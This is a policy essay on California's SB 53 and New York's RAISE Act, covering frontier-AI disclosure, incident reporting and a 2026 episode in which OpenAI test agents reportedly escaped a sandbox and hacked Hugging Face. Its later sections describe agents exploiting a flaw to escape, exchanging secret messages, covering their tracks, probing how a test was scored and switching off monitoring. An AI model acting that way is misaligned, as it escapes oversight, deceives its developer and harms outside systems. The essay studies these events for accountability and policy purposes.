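A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for deciding whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The company sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. It must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. That seems to let a company change a rule, release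 a model under the new rule and explain the change up to a month later.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only list a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card. The company explains in its framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

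If SB 53 had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google could not easily have released it as it did, assuming the model's training passed the computing threshold. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have struggled to argue that a free product with hundreds of millions of users was an evaluation, whatever it called the release.

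SB 53 reduces the risk that compulsory publication discourages testing, but only indirectly. A company's framework has to explain how it assesses its models, and the company must then follow that framework. If it promises ten biology tests, it has to run all ten and summarise the results. But if it runs an eleventh test that the framework doesn't mention, the law doesn't clearly require it to report an unfavourable result.

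Companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This makes it harder for a company to use a legitimate need for secrecy as cover for an embarrassing result, because readers learn that something is missing. But nobody outside the company routinely compares the redacted version with the full one.

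### What only the state gets

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public. Late amendments, listed in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, made the summaries confidential.

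All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
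- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Late amendments narrowed some categories to events that cause harm, according to the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Kolt and colleagues had wanted developers to report near misses, but SB 53 covers few of them. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded that even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold.

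The public cannot obtain these reports under California's open-records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

### Protection for employees

Since the state has no routine way to check a company's reports, it depends heavily on insiders. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague responsible for such matters about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and may not use a contract to prevent them from doing so. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also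 provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

OpenAI could not now use agreements like its old non-criticism ones to stop a safety employee from going to the attorney general. But the new protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist, which is how the public learned of those agreements. The Legislature also removed contractors from the bill. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that an older law protects all other California employees who report a breach of SB 53 to a government agency.

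### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It also bars a large developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

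To qualify for that exception, a statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who glances at two test scores and sincerely declares a model harmless has acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. The bans are not limited to formal reports, so they presumably cover interviews and blog posts. They may also apply when a company presents an accurate low score from half-hearted testing as evidence of safety. An insider would probably have to reveal how weak the testing was, though.

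A participant in the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The compulsory reports limit how much large developers can withhold. But a researcher who would once have blogged about a worrying, ambiguous result may now need a lawyer's approval to publish the post.

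SB 53's fines can reach $1 million per violation, but they apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

### Why a vague framework is safer

SB 53 gives a company a reason to promise less in its safety framework, because breaking those promises can break the law. Suppose a framework contains 20 specific promises, such as a minimum number of days for testing, and that in any launch the company has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If it makes only two such promises and otherwise uses phrases like "appropriate testing", the chance falls to about 4 per cent, even though the company may be less careful.

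A company can also choose which document to make binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The law may therefore not cover promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, although a false statement about catastrophic risk would still be illegal wherever the company made it.

A company still has some reasons to be specific. Its framework has to cover all ten subjects, customers and critics can compare it with competitors' frameworks, and its own staff need usable instructions. But these pressures existed before SB 53, while the legal risk of being specific is new.

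### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

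The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has that rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model.

On OpenAI's reading, the question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode,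 read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

SB 53 treats the two possible violations differently. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI failed to follow its own rules, and the good-faith exception doesn't excuse that. If OpenAI also misdescribed its compliance, the exception could excuse the misstatement, provided the company's reading of the framework was sincere and reasonable. Unclear wording therefore helps a company by making a breach harder to prove and a wrong statement about the breach easier to excuse.

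Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. But OpenAI also exposed itself to the complaint by rating its model High and publishing its reasoning. If it had rated the model lower, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for a complaint. Karnofsky described the same pressure at Anthropic to find that a model falls below a threshold, and a possible fine now adds to that pressure.

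The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so an inquiry could open and close without the public learning of it. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack. His two claims rest on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That case seems unlikely to settle what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

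### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after obtaining amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Like SB 53, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents.

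Kodama and Chen identify two main differences between New York's law and California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and requires more detail in their frameworks. New York also sets up an oversight office, while California sends the reports to an emergency agency and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

A report filed after three days will often be incomplete, but the government may still be able to act on it. New York's requirement for detail could matter more, because it counters companies' incentive to be vague. A company covered by both New York's law and SB 53 will probably write one framework that meets the stricter standard. SB 53 would then require the company to follow the details it added for New York.

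### Box-ticking

A company could satisfy much of SB 53 with documents from which readers learn very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start with press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

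Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, when acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave society exposed. They still want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

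They also think California decides how detailed frameworks are as it implements the law. If so, the state can still make box-ticking harder without passing a new law. Singer helped write the report that inspired SB 53, and other contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well but are not detached observers.

Even a minimal report has some value if the developer must publish it on launch day. In 2025, Google's critics spent weeks asking whether the company had tested its model at all. SB 53 requires large developers to answer that question, at least in summary, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

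### Weak penalties

The Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the bill's passage. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to finish its promised tests, and thinks the state has a one in four chance of detecting and proving a single breach. If it launches without finishing them, its expected fine is at most $250,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

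Supporters can reply that the limit on fines applies to each violation, so a company that breaks several promises may owe several million dollars. A public lawsuit could also do more damage than the fine, especially to a company that markets itself as safe. SB 53 also leaves existing laws in force, and in the Hugging Face case Bonta is using older laws to ask the court to change how OpenAI operates and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. These are good replies, but they mostly apply to breaches that somebody discovers.

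### Compelled speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish opinions on the disputed question of how likely its products are to cause a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California accepted a related argument, holding that the state probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation.

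California would argue that SB 53 mostly requires facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, provided the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have since applied that standard to other commercial disclosures. Release dates, test results and the involvement of outside evaluators fit that standard fairly well. SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own words.

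SB 53's requirement to disclose a safety framework is harder to defend in court than its requirement to disclose test results. The law defines catastrophic risk itself, so even a company that considered AI catastrophes science fiction would have to explain how it manages that risk. It is uncertain how a court would weigh this.

The ban on false statements raises a different problem. States may prohibit misleading advertising, but a chief executive's prediction in an interview about the dangers of AI isn't clearly advertising, and the Supreme Court gives some protection even to false statements outside commerce. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes the ban easier to defend in court but harder to enforce. If a court struck down one part of SB 53, the others could survive because the Legislature made the provisions severable.

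### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law, and President Donald Trump wants a single national policy on AI. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, he issued an executive order discouraging state regulation. Wiener said it was "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

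Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. So far the main state laws are fairly similar. Dunne (2026) argues in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois may become a national standard in practice. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least as strict as California's.

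The requirements for frontier models in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, though the bill's prospects are uncertain. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now supports it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and suggested that state laws could become the basis for a national standard (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

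A federal copy of SB 53 would extend launch-day reporting to the whole country. If it also barred states from going further, it could block New York's faster deadline and Illinois's audits. The national standard could then lack the verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation says is missing from California's law.

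## The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers five days later. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but the company published a good deal about it. In November, California's attorney general used some of that material in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

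### How the facts came out

Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from an isolated test environment, or sandbox, while it was evaluating their hacking skills.

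OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, the victim knew more than the developer, and a rule requiring developers to report what they know would not have helped in those first days. California disputes part of this account. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the sandbox and were misusing other people's systems. The difference matters because OpenAI would have had nothing to report if it missed the signs, but if it ignored them, it chose not to find out what its agents were doing.

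On 26 August OpenAI published a much fuller account, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. METR's reviewers found that several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

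The outside review added detail and changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. A developer that accepted the earlier explanation might hide its answer keys more carefully, which would help less if METR is right.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri described a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Rules like these are useful because a company writes them before it knows how embarrassing the next incident will be. But OpenAI wrote this framework itself and decides which incidents qualify.

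### How long other incidents took to emerge

The table compares the attack with the other main known incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026. Each lag is counted from the end of the event. Where only the month or season is known, the lag is a range covering all possible dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Lag | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
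| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (whose agents) | 3 days; 8 days | Victim, then developer |
| OpenAI: models reach non-public data on Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal | June | By 16 November | 5½ months at most | Developer or outside researchers |
| OpenAI: agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 4 months at most | Developer |
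| OpenAI: agent escapes during training and reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most | Developer |
| Anthropic: Claude hacks three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Developer |
| Meta: model breaks into an outside system | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | Developer |
| Google: Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | 3½ to 4½ months | Press |

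The public learned of the Hugging Face breach within days because the victim noticed and disclosed it. When no victim spoke up, the public usually learned of an incident months later. The exception is the escape of 20 September, which OpenAI reported within five days. By then the company had faced two months of bad publicity, and California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack that month.

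A long lag doesn't prove that a company was hiding something, since it includes the time the company took to notice. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old evaluation runs, and may not have known about them before. A reporting deadline like SB 53's starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't shorten the time before discovery and slightly rewards companies for not looking for incidents.

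The table also omits undisclosed incidents, so the true average lag is longer than the table suggests. Even after disclosure, much about the Australian case remains unclear. In its complaint, California dates the access to June and credits "OpenAI and third parties" jointly with finding the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, so only the deception category could apply. An incident must meet several conditions to fall into that category.

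First, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done this by getting around restrictions and trying to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents may just have used every means they could find to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Later evidence makes deception more likely. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes the agents' messages as secret and reports that the agents schemed to cover their tracks.

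The deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated a control when they escaped from the sandbox, but they did it by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which isn't obviously a form of deception. Whether the escape meets this requirement may depend on whether the agents misled anyone to get out or stay out.

Incidents that occur in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour do not count. OpenAI's evaluation measured how well the agents could hack within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

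Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", meaning a greater risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The attack did little financial damage, and the agents' skills could make a future attack worse, but so could most improvements in AI. However, hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction is arguably close to what the legislators had in mind, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

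Because all three conditions must hold, some doubt about each can make a duty to report unlikely overall. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the agents' conduct counts as deception against OpenAI's controls, an 80 per cent chance that the evaluation exclusion does not apply, and a 30 per cent chance that the incident shows enough additional risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report is about 17 per cent.

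California has reportedly treated the attack as too minor to report under SB 53, yet it considers the same attack part of a public danger serious enough to sue over. Both positions can be legally correct, because the laws set different tests, but together they suggest that the reporting threshold is too high.

Arnold and Llerena object that regulators need reports to learn whether an incident involved deception or revealed a new danger, but the law's definition makes developers determine this before they have to report. The two propose requiring a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or shows that a safeguard has failed. Deception or loss of control alone would also trigger a report. An agency could revise the list as regulators learned which events mattered.

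A broader definition would not help much if the reports still contained so little detail. Existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want answers to questions such as how hard it was to escape from the sandbox, what the instructions encouraged the agents to do, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The August reports covered some of these questions, but only because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let outsiders investigate.

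### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and section 3494 of its Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53 or any other law written for AI.

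SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and breaking another statute can count as unlawful. But the older law has advantages for Bonta. It is not limited to catastrophic risk, and the state can generally prove a practice fraudulent by showing that it was likely to deceive the public, without overcoming SB 53's good-faith exception.

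Most of the statements Bonta calls misleading are assurances about how OpenAI works. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, that its monitoring was robust, and that its sandboxes were secure enough to keep the models from causing damage outside them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards from the models it was testing, and continued even though it had evidence that the remaining protections were too weak.

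Some of these assurances are easier to test than others. OpenAI's logs should show whether anyone was overseeing the agents constantly, but it is much harder to prove that safeguards were not "appropriate". Companies also mean different things by monitoring. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A customer who reads "constant oversight" may well assume that a person is watching.

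The complaint puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing at more than 80, a figure the company gave Bonta's staff. By the time he sued, OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public, roughly a third. The named cases include incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

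Bonta's press statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not all be comparable break-ins. OpenAI admitted losing control of agents, and some of those agents may have only opened a website they were not supposed to visit. Still, at least 53 incidents were missing from the public record two months after OpenAI published its disclosure framework. Either the framework does not cover most losses of control, or OpenAI had not yet applied it to them.

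Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served it with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even so, in response to his questions, OpenAI admitted a number it had not published.

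KPBS reports another allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The charge is serious, especially since OpenAI once made departing staff promise never to criticise it. If the charge is true, such discouragement would also weaken the protection that SB 53 gives to safety employees.

OpenAI says California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with its models' misbehaviour. He said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

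The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support the first half of that reply. But they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own oversight, because a company can have the same problem as its competitors and still misdescribe how it handles that problem. OpenAI also bases its case for its transparency on some of the same reports that Bonta uses against it.

The filing is the latest known step in court, and no judge has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

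### What OpenAI stands to lose

Bonta is seeking a court order, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.

Misleading statements could be far more expensive, because a court might count a violation for each person who received them. The California Supreme Court counted that way in *People v. Superior Court* (1973), a case about false advertising in the sale of encyclopaedias. A judge would not simply multiply $2,500 by the number of ChatGPT users, but the risk of a large penalty gives OpenAI a financial reason to be careful about what it tells the public. A court order on how it tests models might cost it even more by slowing its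 research.

OpenAI was already facing a smaller lawsuit over the same attack. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued on 29 September, alleging that the company had known its agents were out of control. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. It relies on a state anti-hacking law that applies to people who access computers intentionally, so it may have to explain how OpenAI intended something its agents did against its wishes. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

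The non-profit does not claim to have been hacked. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that he acted because somebody ought to sue, and Hugging Face had indicated it would not and had agreed to be bought by Nvidia. Victims of AI incidents will often have similar reasons not to sue, since a large developer may be a customer, supplier or partner of the company its agents attacked. If victims were the only ones who could sue, developers would face much less legal pressure.

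### Whether lawsuits make developers more honest

On the hopeful reading, companies will learn from the California suit not to claim more control over their models than they have. OpenAI's competitors can see which phrases caused it trouble, and their lawyers will presumably ask what "constant oversight" means before approving the phrase. Some companies will respond with vaguer language. But readers lose little when a company drops an assurance it couldn't support, and they may gain if they notice the omission and ask what the oversight consists of.

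Other lawsuits add to this pressure. On 14 October, eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*). The second case shows that staying silent can also lead to a lawsuit.

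On the more pessimistic reading, companies will learn from the suit to publish less. Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. In one from early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A research report about a month later found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also cites OpenAI's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company could have foreseen this one. It would be harder to accuse a developer of ignoring a known danger if it had never warned anyone.

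Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. California's suit names only OpenAI, although Whitmer thinks the anti-hacking law applies to other companies' incidents too. But OpenAI also had the best-known victim and admitted to more than 80 losses of control, so its openness is only one possible reason California chose it.

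Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the incident anyway. Suppose that publishing an incident gives a company a 30 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $100 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If the company hides the incident and someone finds out, a lawsuit is certain and costs $150 million, because the concealment makes the company look worse. Publishing has the lower expected loss only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent.

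The chance of discovery is well above that level for an attack on Hugging Face, which has its own investigators and strong reasons to speak publicly. It may be well below that level when an agent switches off a monitor inside OpenAI. If the chance is 5 per cent, hiding the incident has an expected cost of only $7.5 million. Liability therefore encourages developers to be honest about incidents that outsiders can see, but discourages honesty about those that only the developer can see, which are the ones outsiders most need its help to learn about.

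OpenAI's conduct fits neither reading perfectly. It had not published most of its losses of control before Bonta sued. But it published the report about disabled monitoring at about the time it received his subpoena, and the research report while his investigation was under way. Bonta then used both reports against it. Comparing what OpenAI and its competitors publish in the year after the suit with what they tell regulators privately would provide better evidence.

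### Rewarding a confession

A government can encourage companies to disclose incidents by punishing concealment more severely. In the same example, a company that expects to lose $750 million if someone exposes a hidden incident should publish whenever the chance of discovery is above 4 per cent. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish someone for what they report, makes publishing less risky. If it cut the chance of a lawsuit after publication from 30 to 5 per cent, the company should publish once the chance of discovery was above about 3 per cent.

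American aviation has used safe harbours for half a century. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to collect confidential safety reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

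Airlines have a separate programme, which is a closer model for AI developers. If an airline promptly discloses a violation, stops it and makes a fix the FAA accepts, the agency generally does not seek a fine. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings. Congress has barred people suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, so that investigators can concentrate on the cause rather than on who should pay.

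If AI regulators copied these rules, the Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify for protection, because it had a victim and resembles an accident more than a near miss. The disabled monitors and many of the 80 losses of control might qualify. But a limit on repeat offenders would soon be a problem for a company with dozens of incidents in a few months. Without such a limit, a developer could report one careless test after another without penalty.

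Arnold and Llerena propose milder protections. They would let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding a problem. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice at once and the details later. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a duty to report the results doesn't discourage testing.

Anonymity works less well in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report said that an agent had attacked a large site that hosts open models, anyone who reads the news would know the developer was OpenAI. Combining reports into annual totals protects companies better, but the public then can't tell which developer is improving.

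Confidential reports also need to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena worry that the reports may end up in state agencies with little authority or expertise, and that some state laws restrict what those agencies can share. They want states to pass reports that matter for national security to the federal government. They also note that the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with foreign governments that have signed confidentiality agreements.

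California's suit may make it harder to persuade developers to report confidentially. OpenAI gave the number of incidents to the attorney general during an investigation, and he published it in a complaint and a press statement. He was entitled to do so because OpenAI was answering a law-enforcement inquiry, not reporting under a safe harbour. But other developers may conclude that a number they give the state in private will be publicized. Aviation addresses this fear by having NASA receive reports of mistakes and a different agency punish violations. SB 53 also separates the two roles, but it does not promise companies immunity for what they report.

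California could offer that promise and still punish false assurances. The state would agree not to use an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, provided the report was prompt and complete. The attorney general could still sue over the company's public claims that its tests were under constant oversight. But the incident report may be the best proof that such a claim was false. The state could therefore protect the report but not the facts in it, so that investigators could still demand the original logs or interview the staff. OpenAI would then gain less from reporting an incident, but it could not keep evidence from investigators by including it in a report.

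## Capability-transfer reporting, from the tested model to the deployed one

A developer may run its safety tests on one model, describe a second in its system card and sell a third. The differences can be small, such as an extra filter, or large, such as when a company sells a cheaper model trained to imitate the expensive one it tested. A capability-transfer report would state which capabilities and safety properties the deployed model shares with the models it was derived from. The phrase is not an established legal term, and neither California nor New York requires such a report.

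Without a capability-transfer report, readers have to assume that the tested model's results apply to the deployed one. Google made a similar assumption in 2025, when it relied on tests of Gemini 2.0 to be confident that Gemini 2.5 Pro would stay below Google's danger levels. Developers check carefully that a new model keeps the old one's useful abilities, because customers pay for those. They have less commercial reason to check whether it keeps the old model's refusals and other safety properties.

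Wei and Shu (2026) sum up the worry as "capability is more portable than control" in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*. Their paper contains no experiments, so this is only a hypothesis. Other researchers have gathered better evidence by comparing models with different safeguards, or by training new models on the outputs of old ones.

### One model, with and without safeguards

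*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues for publishing both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. It points out that some models seem safe only because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous. If such a model also has weak refusals, the weakness will matter once the developer builds a more capable successor with the same safeguards.

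Bowen and colleagues found that most developers published only pre-mitigation results, only post-mitigation results, or neither. OpenAI gave both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic post-mitigation tests for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models are now old. Bowen and colleagues also complained in their July 2025 post that OpenAI had yet to publish a system card for deep research, but OpenAI had published one that February.

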